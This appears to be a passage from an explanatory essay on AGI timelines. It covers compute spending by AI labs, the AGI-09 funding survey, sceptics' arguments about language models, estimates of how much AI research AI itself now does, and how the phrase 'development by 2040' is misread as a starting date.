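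Much larger figures also circulate, but they include a lot besides AGI research. Charles Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft made over $210 billion in capital investments in the third quarter and expect to reach $720–740 billion for the year. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports up to $828 billion for five companies in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*. But Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI developers together were probably using less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

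The developers also use much of their computing power to serve customers. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and training and $2.7 billion on running its models for users, so about 60% went to research and training. If that share held for both companies in 2026, OpenAI would be spending about $30 billion a year on computing for research and Anthropic about $24 billion. The true share may be lower because both companies now have many more customers, but the research would still be well funded unless the share were tiny.

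### What $100 billion was supposed to buy

The AGI-09 survey, one of the sources of the 2040 date, also asked what would happen if AGI received enormous funding. Goertzel and colleagues give the sum as $100 billion a year, while AI Impacts gives it as $100 billion with no time period and notes that some participants were shown $1 billion because of a typo. Either way, participants moved their dates by only a few years.

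Many participants thought that AGI needed theoretical breakthroughs from a few dedicated people, and that money couldn't speed these up. Several expected massive funding to slow progress, because researchers would spend their time on administration and on making money. Others feared that all the funding would go to a single approach, as in Japan's Fifth Generation project of the 1980s, and recommended modest grants to many different groups. Goertzel and colleagues think these doubts were sincere, since the participants stood to gain from more funding. But the participants might also have suspected that the money would go to other people, and most of it did.

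The experiment they imagined has now roughly taken place. Research computing at OpenAI and Anthropic alone may cost about $50 billion a year, half of the $100 billion imagined, before counting salaries or any other company. After inflation the share is closer to a third, because $100 billion in 2009 would be about $150 billion today.

The results don't show whether the participants were right about money. GPT-4.5 passed a Turing test fifteen years before their median date. Taking a few years off that date for the extra funding would still have left them about a decade late, so they underestimated either the effect of money or the pace of progress without it. It is hard to tell which, because progress also attracted investment, most of which came after the design behind today's language models had begun to work. Eight researchers, most of them at Google, published that design in 2017, which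 partly supports the participants' belief in small groups, though it took a great deal of computing power to show what the design could do.

The 2040 date from AGI-09 also assumed that funding would stay at ordinary levels, but it has risen. Even someone who shared all the participants' doubts about money should therefore move their date a few years earlier. Most of the spending, though, goes to one family of methods, which is what the participants warned against.

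### Are language models a detour?

According to TechSpot, 76% of respondents to the AAAI's survey thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who contributed to the AAAI's report, called the vast investments in scaling misplaced. If Russell and these respondents are right, companies have spent heavily on something other than AGI, and the research that will lead to it may not have begun.

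The survey had 475 respondents, of whom 67% gave a university as their main affiliation and about 20% were students. The 76% may be a share of fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other AI with a body. If half of the respondents answered the AGI questions, the 76% would be about 180 people.

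Yann LeCun and François Chollet have made the best-known arguments for this view. LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, has called language models an off-ramp on the road to human-level AI. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company that works on "world models", which learn how the physical world behaves. One of his arguments is mathematical. If a model has a probability e of going wrong at each word, the chance that an answer of n words contains no error is

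P = (1 − e)ⁿ

If a language model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting each word wrong, a 1,000-word answer has a 37% chance of being entirely right, and a 10,000-word answer has a chance of about one in 22,000. By this argument, even a very good language model would fail at longer tasks.

The formula assumes that the model never corrects a mistake. If it corrects 99% of them, the chance of getting through 10,000 words with no uncorrected mistakes rises to about 90%. The mathematical results of 2026 would have been practically impossible if errors had accumulated uncorrected, so the argument fails for work that a computer can check. It is stronger for work that can't be checked automatically. In Epoch AI's office tasks, the models tended to stick with their first attempts, which lets errors accumulate.

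Chollet created the ARC tests to measure how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. In 2024 he said that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years, partly because language models had drawn attention away from everything else. He thought these models mostly reused patterns from their training. When OpenAI's o3 did well on the first ARC test that December, he accepted that it could adapt to new problems, and suggested it did so by searching through possible lines of reasoning. The jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores during 2026 is strong evidence against the claim that these systems can't handle anything new.

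His explanation of o3 also makes the AAAI's 76% hard to interpret. If the older models lacked search, scaling them up might never have been enough, but the companies added search within a few years and kept going. A respondent could therefore have been right that scaling alone would fail but wrong to infer that AGI was far away.

The same problem arises with symbolic methods, which use explicit rules and logic instead of patterns learned from data. In the AAAI's survey, 61.8% of respondents thought that at least half of the techniques in any AI that reasons at a human level would have to be symbolic. The proofs of 2026 give this view some support, because the proof-checking language Lean is entirely symbolic. But Lean only checks proofs that a model has found, and nobody can say what percentage of the reasoning is therefore symbolic.

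Two parts of the sceptics' case have survived 2026 better. Models still have trouble retaining what they learn from one week to the next, and they have succeeded almost entirely at tasks done on a computer. The AAAI's chapter on embodied AI goes further than LeCun, arguing that a system can't learn how to act by watching video and has to act in the world itself. Of the third of respondents who chose to answer on this topic, 75% agreed that having a body was important for the future of AI research. A body may matter less under definitions of AGI that cover only cognitive tasks, but memory matters under nearly all definitions. If lasting memory needs a new method, the sceptics will have been right about something essential.

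Even then, it would be odd to conclude that AGI research hadn't begun. In December 1903 Samuel Langley, who had $50,000 from the US War Department, launched an aircraft that fell into the Potomac. The Wright brothers flew nine days later. Langley had the wrong design, but he was doing serious research on flight. Research includes searching for a method and finding out that one doesn't work. LeCun's own company is looking for a better route to human-level AI, so research on an alternative to language models has begun too.

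If the starting point is a working method, it also can't be recognized at the time. If a descendant of today's language models becomes AGI, historians might date the start to 2017, or to the first neural networks in the mid-twentieth century. If some other method succeeds, they will choose a different year, which could even be 2040. Nobody could confirm a forecast of the starting year until AGI existed.

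### When AI does the research

The share of AI research done by AI is more useful for judging how far AGI research has progressed than whether it has begun. As a test of whether it has begun, it would imply that the people who built the first capable models weren't doing research. In a review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues call the degree to which AI speeds up AI research the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains. They suggest that people who expect AGI late should revise their assumptions if AI substantially automates more than 50% of the research.

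It isn't obvious how to measure that percentage. For Sarma and colleagues' own report, for example, language models did most of the drafting, while the human researchers gave directions, checked facts and revised. AI's share was much larger measured in words than in decisions. In August, people at Anthropic likewise still chose the goals and checked the results of research that Claude helped with.

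One way to estimate AI's share of the work is to work backwards from the speed-up. If AI does a share s of the work instantly, the rest takes 1 − s of the original time, so the speed-up is 1/(1 − s). The average speed-up of 4 that Anthropic's staff reported in April would mean that AI did at least 75% of their work. Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 would mean a share of 50%, which is RAND's threshold, and METR's measurements of 1.04 to 1.2 would mean between 4% and 17%. The shares would be higher if AI's part took some time. But these estimates are mostly about programming, and a company could automate all of its programming while people still did most of the thinking about what to try next.

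The companies could narrow this range, since they can see who does what. Sarma and colleagues want them to monitor this in a standard way. They expect each company to hesitate to publish figures that might help competitors or attract regulators, so they suggest joint commitments or an arrangement with governments. Until the companies publish such figures, outsiders can't tell whether the 50% threshold has been passed.

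This is also the only criterion for which someone has forecast a date around 2040. In 2022, Ajeya Cotra gave even odds that AI would be doing most of the work of AI research and engineering by around 2040. Her forecast is the closest to a prediction that research would begin "in earnest" in 2040.

### How an arrival date becomes a starting date

No known survey covers when AGI research will begin. Since the first polls in the 1970s, surveys have been about when machines will reach some level of ability. Goertzel and colleagues describe two that preceded their own. In a poll at a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop, 41% of respondents said computers would take more than fifty years to be able to "simulate every aspect of human intelligence", and another 41% said they never would. In 2007 the entrepreneur Bruce Klein asked 888 people online when AI would surpass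 human-level intelligence, and most expected it within fifty years.

In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute devoted a round of questions to AI's effect on AI research, but the questions it highlighted concerned topics such as programming benchmarks, the hiring of junior staff and the size of data centres. A question about when research would start would have puzzled the participants at AGI-09, since most of them were already doing AI research.

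The word "development" is easy to misread. Experts who expect somebody to develop AGI by 2040 mean that the work will have succeeded by then. A writer might shorten this to "experts expect the development of AGI around 2040", which could also mean that the work will start then. A reader who takes it that way will expect AGI itself years or decades later. She may also conclude that governments will have nothing to regulate until 2040, although the experts who gave that date thought it as likely as not that AGI would already exist by then.
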